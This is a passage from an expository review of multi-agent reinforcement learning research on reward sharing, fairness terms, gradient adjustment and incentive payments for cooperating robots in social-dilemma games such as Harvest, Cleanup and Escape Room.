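Willis and colleagues extended their analysis to larger groups. In their main example, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives others a total benefit of 3, so the level for two players is 3/4. If a robot's cooperation helps all n − 1 others equally, and each robot shares equally with all the others, the level is

c / (c + d(n − 1))

where c is the total benefit to others and d is the cost of cooperating. It falls as the group grows because each robot holds a smaller stake in any one companion.

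The level need not fall if each robot's behaviour affects only a few others. Suppose robots circulate in a ring and each can help only the one behind it. Sharing reward with the whole fleet is wasteful, because most of it goes to robots that don't affect the giver. Each robot need only pass a quarter of its reward to the robot that helps it.

| Whom a robot's cooperation helps | Whom it shares with | 3 robots | 10 robots | 100 robots |
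|---|---|---|---|---|
| All others equally | All others equally | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| The next robot in a ring | All others equally | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| The next robot in a ring | Only the robot that helps it | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Willis and colleagues define the general self-interest level as the best value that any such arrangement can reach. In a circle where each robot's effect on the others halves with each step of distance, the level falls no lower than 0.43, however large the group. A fleet in which robots mainly obstruct their neighbours could therefore keep strong individual rewards, provided the reward formula counts neighbours and not the fleet average. But if one robot acts as a hub, interacting with all the others while they interact only with it, the level drops as fast as in the first row, because the hub has to give every other robot a stake in its own success.

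Linear programming can find the best arrangement, but the number of conditions to check roughly doubles with each added player. Solving one example on a laptop took 0.02 seconds with 8 players and 86 seconds with 17.

Sharing equally can also leave a coordination problem. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. With s = 3/5, any outcome with two cooperators is stable, but equal sharing doesn't determine which player should not cooperate. Unequal transfers can solve this if the players choose that player in advance, but the players that give the most then keep only 3/11 of their own rewards.

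### A payment or a preference

A robot trained on the weighted reward learns the same policy whether the other robot's share is real money or just a number in the training program, but the difference matters to the robot's owner. In a transfer, each robot gives up part of its earnings and receives part of the others', so the total stays the same. With an altruistic preference, a robot gets credit for another's success while the other keeps all of its earnings. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, a short version of the earlier work, stress that their method redistributes existing rewards and does not rely on altruism.

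The robot from the previous section can give up 3 deliveries so that a competitor's robot makes 5 more. With s = 1/2, it learns to do this because its weighted reward rises by 1. If the weight exists only in the robot's reward function, the robot's owner still loses the 3 deliveries. If the two companies actually exchange half of their earnings, each gains the value of 1 delivery.

A real transfer of reward between owners requires a binding agreement and a currency that both value equally. Even then, some owners would refuse. Willis and colleagues point out that a player in Chicken who expects the other to swerve can earn 4 without an agreement and only 3 with one. A company that owns the whole fleet avoids these problems because every delivery belongs to it, whichever robot makes it.

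### Estimating the level by training

Nobody can write out the payoff matrix of a game that lasts thousands of steps, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the self-interest level by training players at different exchange rates. They used three games from Melting Pot, a standard test suite, including seven-player versions of Harvest and Cleanup.

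The researchers began with one player and gradually added others, training each on its individual reward. In Harvest, groups of up to four kept the apples growing, but groups of five or more stripped the patches. They then lowered s for the full group in nine stages, training for 9,000 episodes at each. At first a player's own reward counted 20 times as much as any one companion's, and by the end the two counted equally. The estimated level is the largest s at which the collective return was not statistically worse than the best they measured.

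Starting from selfish policies makes the test demanding. If sharing can dislodge an established selfish habit, cooperation probably does not depend on a lucky start. These are the average collective returns from five runs, near the point where behaviour changed:

| Own reward : each companion's | s | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 5 : 2 | 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
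| 2 : 1 | 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 5 : 3 | 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The share of their own reward that players could keep lies between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. They had to give away around 70% to 75%, but split among six companions, that is only about 12% each. The Cleanup result fits the *SocialJax* result in the previous section, where a mixed reward with the same 2:1 ratio of a player's own reward to each companion's nearly doubled the return of the pure team reward.

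Willis and colleagues then trained new groups from players that had learned alone and had no selfish habits towards others. In both games, the estimated level gave the best results, including better results than the team reward. They suggest that the larger individual share makes it easier for players to tell what their own actions achieved. Players also learned to cooperate at a slightly larger s, but more slowly, so the estimates are somewhat conservative.

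The method compares learners' results with what they achieve when they share more of their rewards, which may be far from the best possible. In Harvest, a single trained player collected more apples than seven cooperating players did, so even with a team reward, the group would have done better if six of them had stayed idle.

The third game, Externality Mushrooms, has no self-interest level. Its five players can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, green ones, which reward everyone, or blue ones, which reward everyone else. Madhushani and colleagues had described the game as similar to Chicken, but Willis and colleagues found that sharing rewards slightly lowered the collective return, which was highest when one player defected. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish player gains by eating green ones, since it is rewarded again when others eat the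 new ones. Players trained in a full group from the start did not learn this and ate almost only red mushrooms. Their low scores came from this failure to learn, but someone who saw only the scores could not tell it from a social dilemma.

### Do mixed groups do better?

The robots in a fleet need not all have the same weight. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, compared uniform groups with mixed ones. Their formula differs from the cosine formula above:

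own − w·|target angle − actual angle|

The actual angle is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the player's own, and w sets the strength of the penalty. This formula penalises a 45° player for earning either more or less than the others, so an angle in this study doesn't mean the same as in the cosine formula.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 players, five at a time, in versions of Harvest and Cleanup. Equality runs from 0, when one player gets everything, to 1, when all get the same.

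| Population | Harvest return | Harvest equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

Groups of only altruists had very unequal results. Each player was rewarded when the others received more than it did, but someone had to collect the apples, and a few players came to specialise in collecting them. In mixed groups, players with higher angles cleaned more of the river and more often left the last apple in a patch.

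McKee and colleagues concluded that mixed groups learn better policies because the typical player in them earned more. The evidence is weak. Only the two 45° rows compare groups with the same average angle, and the gap between them is small relative to the variation between runs. The striking Cleanup result came from a mixed group with an average of 75°, but there was no uniform group at 75° to compare it with, so the average angle may explain the result better than the mixture does.

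Later work found a narrower benefit. Madhushani and colleagues, using the cosine formula, trained players with angles from −15° to 75° and obtained a range of behaviour from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating. Players without such weights all behaved much alike. The researchers then trained a new, selfish player against each set and tested it with unfamiliar partners. Scores run from 0 for the worst player tested to 1 for the best:

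| Game | Trained with mixed angles | Trained with selfish players |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Chicken | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Training with varied partners helped in the Stag Hunt, where the new player learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned always to defect. Its training partners either always cooperated or always defected, so none punished it for defecting. Giving partners different fixed weights varies their habits but does not make them respond to how they are treated.

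### What the formula takes for granted

To calculate the weighted reward, a robot needs the other robots' rewards, which it cannot sense. Its camera may show that another robot has stopped, but not how much reward that robot lost by waiting. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) state the usual assumption that each player knows the others' rewards. A simulator can easily provide them during training, and a finished policy no longer needs them because it chooses actions from observations alone. The assumption is harder to meet when robots keep learning after deployment, or when rival companies would need one another's reward data, as they would with a team reward.

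The rewards must also be on the same scale. Suppose robot 2's owner records everything in units a tenth the size, so that all its payoffs in the matrix are 10 times as large. Robot 2 now appears to lose ten points by cooperating, while robot 1 gains only two. Robot 2 will cooperate only if s is at most 1/6, and even a team reward would teach it to defect, although the job itself has not changed. The constant handicap of 5 that Demir and colleagues imposed on one player would not cause this problem here, because it lowers the value of both choices equally, but it would affect the formula of McKee and colleagues, which compares the players' reward levels directly.

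A single fixed weight may also suit some encounters and not others. Suppose s = 0.6 for every robot in a warehouse. The robots cooperate in a corridor with the payoffs above. But at a loading bay where jumping the queue raises a robot's reward by 4 and lowers another's by 5, cooperation requires s to be at most 5/9, or about 0.56, so the same robots jump the queue. Setting s = 1/2 would work in both places, but it would weaken the individual signal throughout the warehouse when only the bay requires it. Roesch and colleagues take a similarly cautious approach in their measure for longer two-player games, where the most tempting state sets α for the whole game.

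In practice that value is hard to calculate. Roesch and colleagues set α by hand when they tested their reward in Cleanup and Harvest, and α = 100 clearly improved the collective return in both. At α = 100, a player's own reward counts for only 1% more than anyone else's, so this was almost a pure team reward. The results are evidence that sharing rewards helps, but not that the theory can find the right amount of sharing.

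### Letting the balance change during training

Some newer methods adjust the balance during training. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), players give away part of their reward, and how much they give depends on their relationships with one another. Some path-finding robots learn to choose their own SVO angle.

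Other researchers keep the rewards unchanged and change how the policy learns from them. A policy is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers. Each training update moves those numbers in the direction that raises the return fastest, called the gradient. A robot can calculate one gradient for its individual return and another for the collective return. The two conflict when a small step along either one would lower the other return.

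*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) proposes FCGrad, which checks for such conflicts at every update. If there is none, it uses a fixed mixture of the two gradients. If there is one, it compares the robot's own expected return with the group average and follows the gradient of whichever is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other.

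A policy with only two adjustable numbers might have an individual gradient of (1, 0) and a collective gradient of (−1, 1), which disagree about the first number. If the robot is earning less than average, FCGrad changes the individual gradient to (½, ½). A small step in that direction still raises the robot's own return and keeps the collective return level, because the two changes' effects on it cancel out (−½ + ½ = 0). If the robot is earning more than average, FCGrad does the reverse and aims the step at the collective return.

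Kim and Sycara give a proof that neither return falls if the steps are small enough. When the gradients conflict, this holds only approximately, because a step that initially leaves a return unchanged can still lower it slightly if the surface is curved. Their second proof, that every player ends up with the same return, assumes that conflicts keep recurring, which they acknowledge may not happen.

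They tested the method with four players in Cleanup and Harvest, where some players started in better places than others, and with two players in a coin-collecting game. The table shows the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality in which 0 means everyone earns the same.

| Training method | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Team reward | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
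| Fixed mixture of gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Cleanup, FCGrad matched the team reward's average return and raised the worst-off player's return. Under the team reward, one player had mostly cleaned while another took most of the apples. The fixed mixture alone removed more than half of this inequality, and handling conflicts reduced it by a smaller amount. FCGrad still needs a weight for updates without conflict, and Kim and Sycara set it separately for each game, with a collective share of 0.5 for Coins, 0.7 for Cleanup and 0.8 for Harvest.

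An earlier method, Altruistic Gradient Adjustment, follows the collective gradient but corrects it using the individual gradient and the curvature of the collective return. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, illustrate it with a two-player game. Training on the total reward alone reached the best joint result, but one player's reward rose and fell sharply along the way. Altruistic Gradient Adjustment reached the same result while keeping that player's reward high. They also report better results than competing methods in Cleanup, Harvest and a StarCraft II battle with ten controlled units. In Kim and Sycara's tests, however, the method failed to learn properly in Cleanup and did worse than FCGrad in Harvest. Kim and Sycara developed FCGrad, and their tests used unequal starting positions, so the results don't show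 which method is better in general.

In the coin game, helping the worse-off player can lower the total reward. Each player earns 1 for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Fifteen out of sixteen coins are green. The total is highest if each player takes only its own colour, which leaves the red player with very little. Whenever the red player takes a green coin that the green player would have taken, the total falls by 2, because the pair loses 1 instead of gaining 1. FCGrad brought the two players to almost equal returns, which in this game means giving up some of the collective return. Two separate owners might accept that loss, but a single owner who only wants the highest total would not.

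## Can a reward for fairness share out the costly work?

Mixing each robot's reward with the others' can raise the group's total but still leave a few robots with nearly all the unrewarded work. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* reports an extreme case from Cleanup, where cleaning the river earns nothing but lets apples grow for everyone. Five players that valued the others' average reward alongside their own collected 1,530 apples per episode. The two players with the lowest rewards did 96% of the cleaning, and one of them earned nothing. The player with the highest reward took a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning.

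A team reward does not correct this, because an apple adds the same amount to the total whoever eats it. Some researchers therefore add a fairness term to each robot's reward. Their learning experiments all used simulated games, but a related planning method has also run on small wheeled robots.

### Penalties for being behind and for being ahead

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for how people react to unequal payoffs. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it to Markov games. Each player learns from the reward

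uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the player's individual reward, N is the number of players, and each sum runs over all the other players j. The α term penalizes the player for having earned less than others, and the β term for having earned more. Hughes and colleagues loosely call the two terms envy and guilt.

Players rarely collect apples at the same moment, so comparing their rewards one step at a time would mean little. The formula instead compares running totals in which old rewards gradually fade:

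eᵢ(t) = γλ · eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

The discount factor γ and a second number λ, also between 0 and 1, together set how fast they fade.

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In an example with three robots and γλ = 0.9, robots 1 and 2 have been collecting apples and each has a running total of 10, while robot 3 has been cleaning and has 0. If robot 1 collects another apple, its total becomes 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, and robot 2's total falls to 9.

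| | Individual reward | Running total | Envy penalty | Guilt penalty | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.05 × (1 + 10)/2 = 0.275 | 0.725 |
| Robot 2 | 0 | 9 | 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 | 0.05 × 9/2 = 0.225 | −2.725 |
| Robot 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 × (10 + 9)/2 = 47.5 | 0 | −47.5 |

Guilt directly penalizes the robot that takes more. Each apple widens robot 1's lead by 1, and that extra lead fades over many steps, adding up to about 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. At β = 0.05, the resulting penalty is 0.5, so while robot 1 is ahead of both others, an apple is worth only about half as much to it as it would be without guilt. Cleaning also reduces the penalty, because it lets the others catch up. If β were 0.1, a robot in the lead would gain almost nothing from another apple.

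Envy works through punishment. In both Cleanup and Harvest, players can fire a beam that takes 1 point from the player who fires it and 50 from the player it hits. If robot 3 hits robot 1 in this step, robot 1's running total drops to −40, and robot 3's reward rises from −47.5 to about −27. Robot 3 has lost a point and collected nothing, but its reward is higher because one of the robots ahead of it has fallen behind. Robot 1 may then learn to avoid whatever gets it punished.

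### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents and tested guilt and envy separately. In Cleanup, guilt greatly raised the collective return, but only when most of the group had it. Envy did not help, because a fine discourages eating without encouraging cleaning.

In Harvest, where overpicking destroys the apples, the results were reversed. Guilt helped only a little, because the size of a player's lead depended on the rapidly changing layout of the apples. Envy helped much more, even when only one player in five had it, because that player fined the others for overpicking. But each fine reduced the group's total reward by the value of 51 apples.

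The benefit also depended on timing, and it disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties. Overpicking does its harm much later, so learners have trouble connecting the harm to the overpicking, whereas an inequity penalty arrives almost at once. Part of the improvement therefore came from warning the players early rather than from dividing the rewards fairly.

Even with guilt, two of the five players in Cleanup did most of the cleaning. The formula compares only what players earn, so a group can meet its standard while the same players always clean. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilt also makes a player easy to exploit. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked whether guilt was a bad idea for a designer who controls only some of the players. Another doubted that the results would hold beyond the selected games.

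The retest in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* supports that doubt. In a seven-player version of Harvest, players with the 2018 reward either fired at one another or almost stopped picking, and the collective return ended at −1,935. In Cleanup, a strong guilt penalty stopped them from eating at all, as the arithmetic above suggests, so the researchers had to use a weak one. They think the running total causes the problem because it covers only the past. It makes a cleaner look badly off next to a player with a fresh apple, even though the cleaner will soon get apples from its work too.

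Their own version adds an estimate of what each player can expect to earn from its current position. Players don't need to know each other's actual rewards. Each learns to predict its own reward and uses that model to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees them do. In Cleanup, each of the five players then took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. They averaged 270 apples each, and their total was about 12% lower than that of the group in which two players did nearly everything. This is good evidence that a fairness reward can share out costly work, at least when players can see the whole map. Cooperation collapsed when each player saw only the area around it, as most physical robots do. The players' estimates of future earnings were then based on different parts of the map, so they reacted to inequalities that did not exist.

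Some jobs can be shared only by taking turns. In a game called Escape Room, three of five players must each take a penalty of 1 to pull a lever at the same time so that the other two can leave and receive a reward of 10 each. Groups that learned to escape left the same players at the lever in every episode. The researchers then added a fairness term that tracked everyone's estimated rewards across episodes and gave less weight to the gains of players that had been ahead. This removed a reason to refuse the lever and spread the penalties among the players. But the group's total reward was only about a quarter of the best possible, because the players still had to coordinate without knowing whose turn it was.

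### Adding fairness to altruism

Wei and colleagues combine fairness with the weighted reward from the previous section. Where s is the share a robot gives to its own return, each of two robots maximises

(s·own^ρ + (1 − s)·other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

This reward also uses future returns for "own" and "other". When ρ = 1, it is their ordinary weighted sum. Lowering ρ reduces the reward for unequal returns.

For Cleanup, Wei and colleagues chose s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. An even split of 5 each is worth 5 to a robot whatever ρ is. If the robot gets nothing and the other gets 10, the weighted sum is 7, which is more than 5, so training on it would lead the robot to give everything away. With ρ = 0.2, the same outcome is worth 0.7⁵ × 10, or about 1.7, which is much less than the even split.

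The researchers tested two players in a hard version of Cleanup, where half of all cleaning attempts failed. They counted a player as a cleaner if it tried to clean at least 50 times in a 1,000-step episode. In the two equality columns, 1 means an even split and 0 means that one player had everything or did everything.

| Reward | Collective return per step | Equality of reward | Equality of cleaning | Runs in which both cleaned |
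|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Team | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |

Inequity aversion evened out the apples more than the work, mostly by leading the player that did not clean to leave some apples for the one that did. The combined reward got both players to clean. The total also rose, probably because one cleaner could not keep up when half its attempts failed. When cleaning always worked, both players cleaned in only six of ten runs.

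Wei and colleagues also varied the two settings separately. Reducing a player's own share s (more altruism) increased the amount of cleaning, although at very low values the work became uneven again. Reducing ρ (more fairness) hardly changed the amount of cleaning but divided it more evenly. In Harvest, which has no separate job to share out, rewards were nearly equal under every method, and moderate changes in ρ made no significant difference.

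### What counts as equal when robots differ?

All these formulas treat a difference in reward as a sign of unfairness, which makes sense for identical players. But real fleets may include robots with different speeds, loads and batteries, so an hour of cleaning may drain one robot's battery and barely affect another's.

*JaxRobotarium* (2025), a platform for training robot teams and running them on real machines, includes a transport task with two kinds of robot. Two robots move 0.45 units per step and carry 5 units of material, while the other two move 0.15 and carry 15. Over a long route, both kinds deliver material at the same rate, but the fast robots make three times as many trips. Rewarding each delivery would therefore make the slow robots look exploited, while rewarding each unit of material would show no difference between the two kinds.

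Robots may also value the same thing differently. In one *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* test, two of five Cleanup players received a reward of 2 per apple, while the other three received 1. Under every method, the two groups ate about the same number of apples, so the first group ended with about twice the reward. Whether this result counts as equal depends on whether one compares apples or rewards.

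Demir and colleagues showed that the wrong comparison can do harm. They trained ten players in a version of Harvest where an apple was worth 1.5 to five of them and 0.5 to the others. Suppose one player of each kind picks apples at the same rate, and their running reward totals reach 15 and 5. With only these two players and the α of 3 used in the experiment, the low-reward player would lose 3 × 10 = 30 at every step for being behind, although both behaved identically. In training, the low-reward players stopped moving, and the high-reward players took the remaining apples. The angle-based reward of McKee and colleagues failed because low-reward players learned to narrow the gap by using a beam to remove high-reward players from the game.

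The correction is to measure each player against its own range:

(running total − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

If the ranges in the example run from 0 to 30 and from 0 to 10, both players are at 0.5, so neither is penalized. The same correction also works in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, where one player has a handicap of 5. The exploiter's −5 becomes 1 because it is the highest value in that player's range, and the victim's −3 becomes 0 because it is the lowest in the victim's range.

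Demir and colleagues also gave a stronger fairness term to players with a greater effect on their surroundings, on the principle that those with an advantage owe more to the group. In the Harvest example, the multiplier was 6 for high-reward players and 4 for low-reward ones. Another change limited each player to information from players it could see, but those players could pass on their latest estimates for players out of view.

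With all three changes, both kinds of player cooperated in Harvest. Low-reward players no longer singled out high-reward ones, and returns were higher. In the two-player coin game, where one player's coins were worth more, each player learned to take only its own colour. The researchers tested the changes together, so each one's contribution is unknown. They also set the multipliers by hand. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) avoids hand-tuned penalties by making fairness a constraint that a team of different kinds of agents must meet.

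A robot's range can be the result of unfair treatment. In the experiments of Perolat and colleagues, the first player to guard a walled patch could keep the others out. A player shut out this way might have a highest running total of only 2, while a guard's might be 30. If the first player had 1 and the guard had 15, both would be halfway up their ranges, so their scores under the formula would be equal despite the unfairness. Demir and colleagues leave unequal access to resources for future work.

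*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) uses logarithms instead of ranges. Each of two players maximises log(own) + α·log(other), so the percentage change in a reward matters, not the absolute change. The best choice therefore stays the same if one owner records rewards in units a tenth the size, whereas it can change under a plain weighted sum.

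Logarithms can also make cooperation easier to reach. In the game of Chicken from the first section (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4), mutual cooperation is stable if α is at least

log(T/R) / log(R/S) ≈ 0.26

With ordinary rewards, α would have to be at least (T − R)/(R − S) = 0.5. The threshold is lower with logarithmic rewards because the exploiter gains only a third while its victim loses two thirds. However, logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so a designer would first have to add a constant to payoffs such as −1 and −3, and the size of the constant would affect the threshold.

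Payments can also equalise outcomes. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) had a central party learn a single contract to offer to every player. The contract equalised outcomes between players of different types in a sequential social dilemma without reducing overall performance. The problem that Demir and colleagues found may therefore come less from aiming for equality than from penalising players for a gap they cannot close by cooperating.

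### Sending the cheaper robot into danger

Some jobs carry a risk of losing the robot. *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (Butler, Certório and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that tends to send less valuable robots nearer to hazards. Each robot calculates a short route from a known map of the hazards, shares it with the others and revises it based on their plans, without any learning.

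A robot's own score is the information it gathers, minus a penalty for covering the same ground as other robots, minus the risk on its route multiplied by the robot's value, λᵢ. The planner adds every other robot's score, weighted by that robot's value relative to the first robot's (λⱼ/λᵢ). Butler and colleagues based this on Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology, under which an animal helps a relative if the relative's benefit, multiplied by how closely the two are related, is greater than the helper's loss.

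In one test, two robots had a value of 40 and two had a value of 15. A lower-value robot multiplies a higher-value teammate's score by 40/15, or about 2.7, so it will give up 1 point if that teammate gains 0.5, because 0.5 × 2.7 is more than 1. A higher-value robot will give up 1 point for a lower-value teammate only if that teammate gains more than about 2.7.

A robot's value, λ, counts twice because it multiplies both the risk and the score that contains the risk. Any route change that improves a robot's combined score also raises the λ-weighted sum of all the scores, in which risk has a weight of λ². The same hazard therefore counts (40/15)² ≈ 7 times as much for a valuable robot as for a cheap one. If an owner set λ to the replacement price, the planner would protect expensive robots far more than their prices justify.

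Butler and colleagues simulated four robots and two hazards, with 50 trials for each of five team configurations. The altruistic planner explored the area about as well as a planner in which each robot considered only its own score, and it kept the robots farther apart. When the team included valuable robots, it also lowered the total risk weighted by value. That total can fall even if the robots face more danger overall, as long as the less valuable ones face it.

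The researchers then ran the planner in real time on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a robot test arena, while a separate safety controller kept them from colliding. The test showed that real robots can carry out such plans. It did not measure how the results compared with the selfish planner's, so the evidence that altruism shifts the risk comes only from simulation.

These methods would divide the costly work differently. Suppose a warehouse has a new, fast robot and an old, slow one, and one of them has to clean a dusty aisle that wears out motors. Under equal shares, each robot would go in half the time. The principle behind the multipliers of Demir and colleagues would give the fast robot more of the cleaning, because it can do more. Butler and colleagues' planner would tend to send the old one, because losing it would matter less.

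A company that owns all the robots can reasonably choose the last option, since it pays for either motor. If the robots belong to different companies, the owner of the old robot would be paying to protect a competitor's machine. Each owner would also have a reason to overstate its robot's value, because a higher λ makes the other robots take more of the risk.

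## Can robots pay, punish or judge one another into cooperating?

A designer who builds fairness or altruism into a robot decides in advance how much it will do for others, and the robot's owner may want neither. Robots with separate owners could instead change one another's rewards while they learn, by paying for help, fining harm or judging one another's conduct. In principle, each robot can then keep pursuing its own reward. All the learning robots in the experiments described here were simulated, and one experiment also tested 120 people.

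### Why gifts are hard to learn

The simplest payment is a gift. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) gave each of ten players in Harvest an extra action that divided 1 point among the players in front of the giver. In one version, the giver lost that point. In two others, gifts came from a separate budget that players could not spend on themselves. The budget was either 40 points per episode or 1 point for every two apples collected.

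Gifts helped only when they reduced the giver's own reward. With free gifts or none at all, the players stripped the apple patches and their harvests slumped for about 2,000 episodes. Players that gave up reward to make gifts avoided the slump and reached their best harvest nearly 2,000 episodes earlier. But as in the earlier Harvest experiments, the apples lasted because players used the beam on one another, and the players that gave up reward started doing this sooner.

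*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) proves that in a single encounter a robot always does better by giving nothing. A gift of 1 lowers the giver's reward by 1 whatever the others do, and it cannot affect choices they make at the same time. Adding gifts to a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma therefore leaves mutual defection as the only stable outcome.

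Gifts can still help learners reach a good outcome that was already stable. In one version of the Stag Hunt that Wang and colleagues used, hunting together earns 2 each, foraging always earns 1, and hunting alone earns −6. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting is better only when

2p − 6(1 − p) > 1, or p > 7/8.

Early in training, few partners are reliable enough to make hunting worth the risk. Learners that could give gifts ended up hunting together more often. Wang and colleagues explain that early gifts made hunting less risky, and the giving then died out.

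The relationship-based method of Kong and colleagues sets how much of each reward robots pass on, so they don't need to learn that giving benefits them. The group's total reward stays the same.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish robot has reason to pay another only if the payment changes what the recipient does later. Robots trained with ordinary reinforcement learning have trouble learning this because the giver loses the payment at once, while the recipient may need many training updates, spread over many episodes, before it behaves differently.

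### Paying for what the other robot will learn

Yang, Li and colleagues designed a method for this problem, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020). They tested it in Escape Room, the lever game from the previous section. In the two-robot version, one robot loses 1 by opening the door, which lets the other leave and earn 10. If both stay where they are, neither earns anything.

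Suppose the robot that leaves pays the one that opens the door:

| Payment | Robot that opens the door | Robot that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 |

Any payment above 1 and below 10 makes both robots better off than if they had stayed put. The total is 9 in every row, so the payment only determines how they divide it. Yang and colleagues capped payments at 2, so the robot at the lever could gain at most 1 while the other kept at least 8.

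A LIO robot has an ordinary policy for its own actions and a separate neural network that decides how much to pay each of the others. Such a payment is an incentive reward, meaning a reward that one robot sends to another to change what the other learns. Training repeats four steps:

1. The robots play an episode. The giver's payment network sees what the other robots choose to do and sets a payment for each.
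2. Each receiver adds these payments to its individual reward and updates its policy to increase the total.
3. The robots play a new episode with their updated policies.
4. The giver checks its own individual return in the new episode and adjusts its payment network to increase that return.

For the last step, the giver needs to know how its payments affected its return by way of the receiver's learning. LIO calculates this as a product:

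effect of payment on giver's return = (effect of payment on receiver's policy) × (effect of receiver's policy on giver's return)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot in Escape Room opens the door in 10% of episodes. Without payment, its next update would lower this to 9%, because opening the door lowers its reward by 1. A payment of 2 from the robot that leaves would raise it to 12% instead. The extra 3 percentage points are worth 0.3 to the robot that leaves (3% of its reward of 10). The payment reduces that robot's reward by 0.2 on average, because it pays only in the 10% of episodes when the door opens. An ordinary learner accounts only for the loss of 0.2, while LIO also accounts for the later gain of 0.3.

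The same reasoning applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section. Defecting gains a robot 1, so each update makes the receiver more cooperative only if

payment for cooperating − payment for defecting > 1.

The giver gains 2 whenever the other robot cooperates, so a payment between 1 and 2 benefits both. Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO robots reach mutual cooperation in this game. However, neither the proof nor the matching experiment deducted payments from the giver's reward, so nothing kept the payments below 2.

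### Who bears the cost of the payments?

In the other games, LIO does charge the giver. It subtracts the total payments, multiplied by a weight α, from the quantity that the payment network is trained to maximise. Unusually, the charge does not enter the reward that trains the giver's ordinary policy. Yang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the ordinary policy doesn't set the payments.

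If α, the weight on the payer's loss, is too large, the robots stop paying before any of them has learned what the payments do. If it is zero, they may pay for no useful purpose. In Cleanup, α was 0.0001, so a payment of 2 counted as a loss of 0.0002. In Escape Room, payers lost the full amount but learned from that loss at a tenth of the rate they used for the benefits. If a company had to pay out of its robot's earnings, every payment would count in full. The experiments are therefore good evidence that payments can steer another robot's learning, but weaker evidence that selfish robots would learn to pay if they bore the full loss.

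In Escape Room, LIO came close to the highest possible total, which is 9 for two robots and 8 for three robots when two have to pull the lever. It also solved a version with five robots. Independent learners either stayed where they were or rushed to the closed door. When Yang and colleagues gave ordinary learners a payment action, results varied widely across 20 runs, and only some succeeded.

In the main version of LIO, each robot has direct access to the other robots' policies and to how they learn. In another version, each robot estimates the others' policies from their behaviour. This version also solved the game with two and three robots, but more slowly, and each robot still needed access to the others' observations and rewards.

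LIO does not guarantee fair pay. In one test, one robot could only pull a lever to open a door, and the other could only leave through it. Together they earned a total reward close to 9, but the robot that opened the door lost reward on average, even after being paid. Yang and colleagues explain that once this robot was in the habit of pulling the lever, it rarely tried anything else, so the other robot could pay it less than the 1 point it lost by pulling and still get its help. LIO also doesn't let robots refuse payments, which becomes a problem when robots try to abuse the system.

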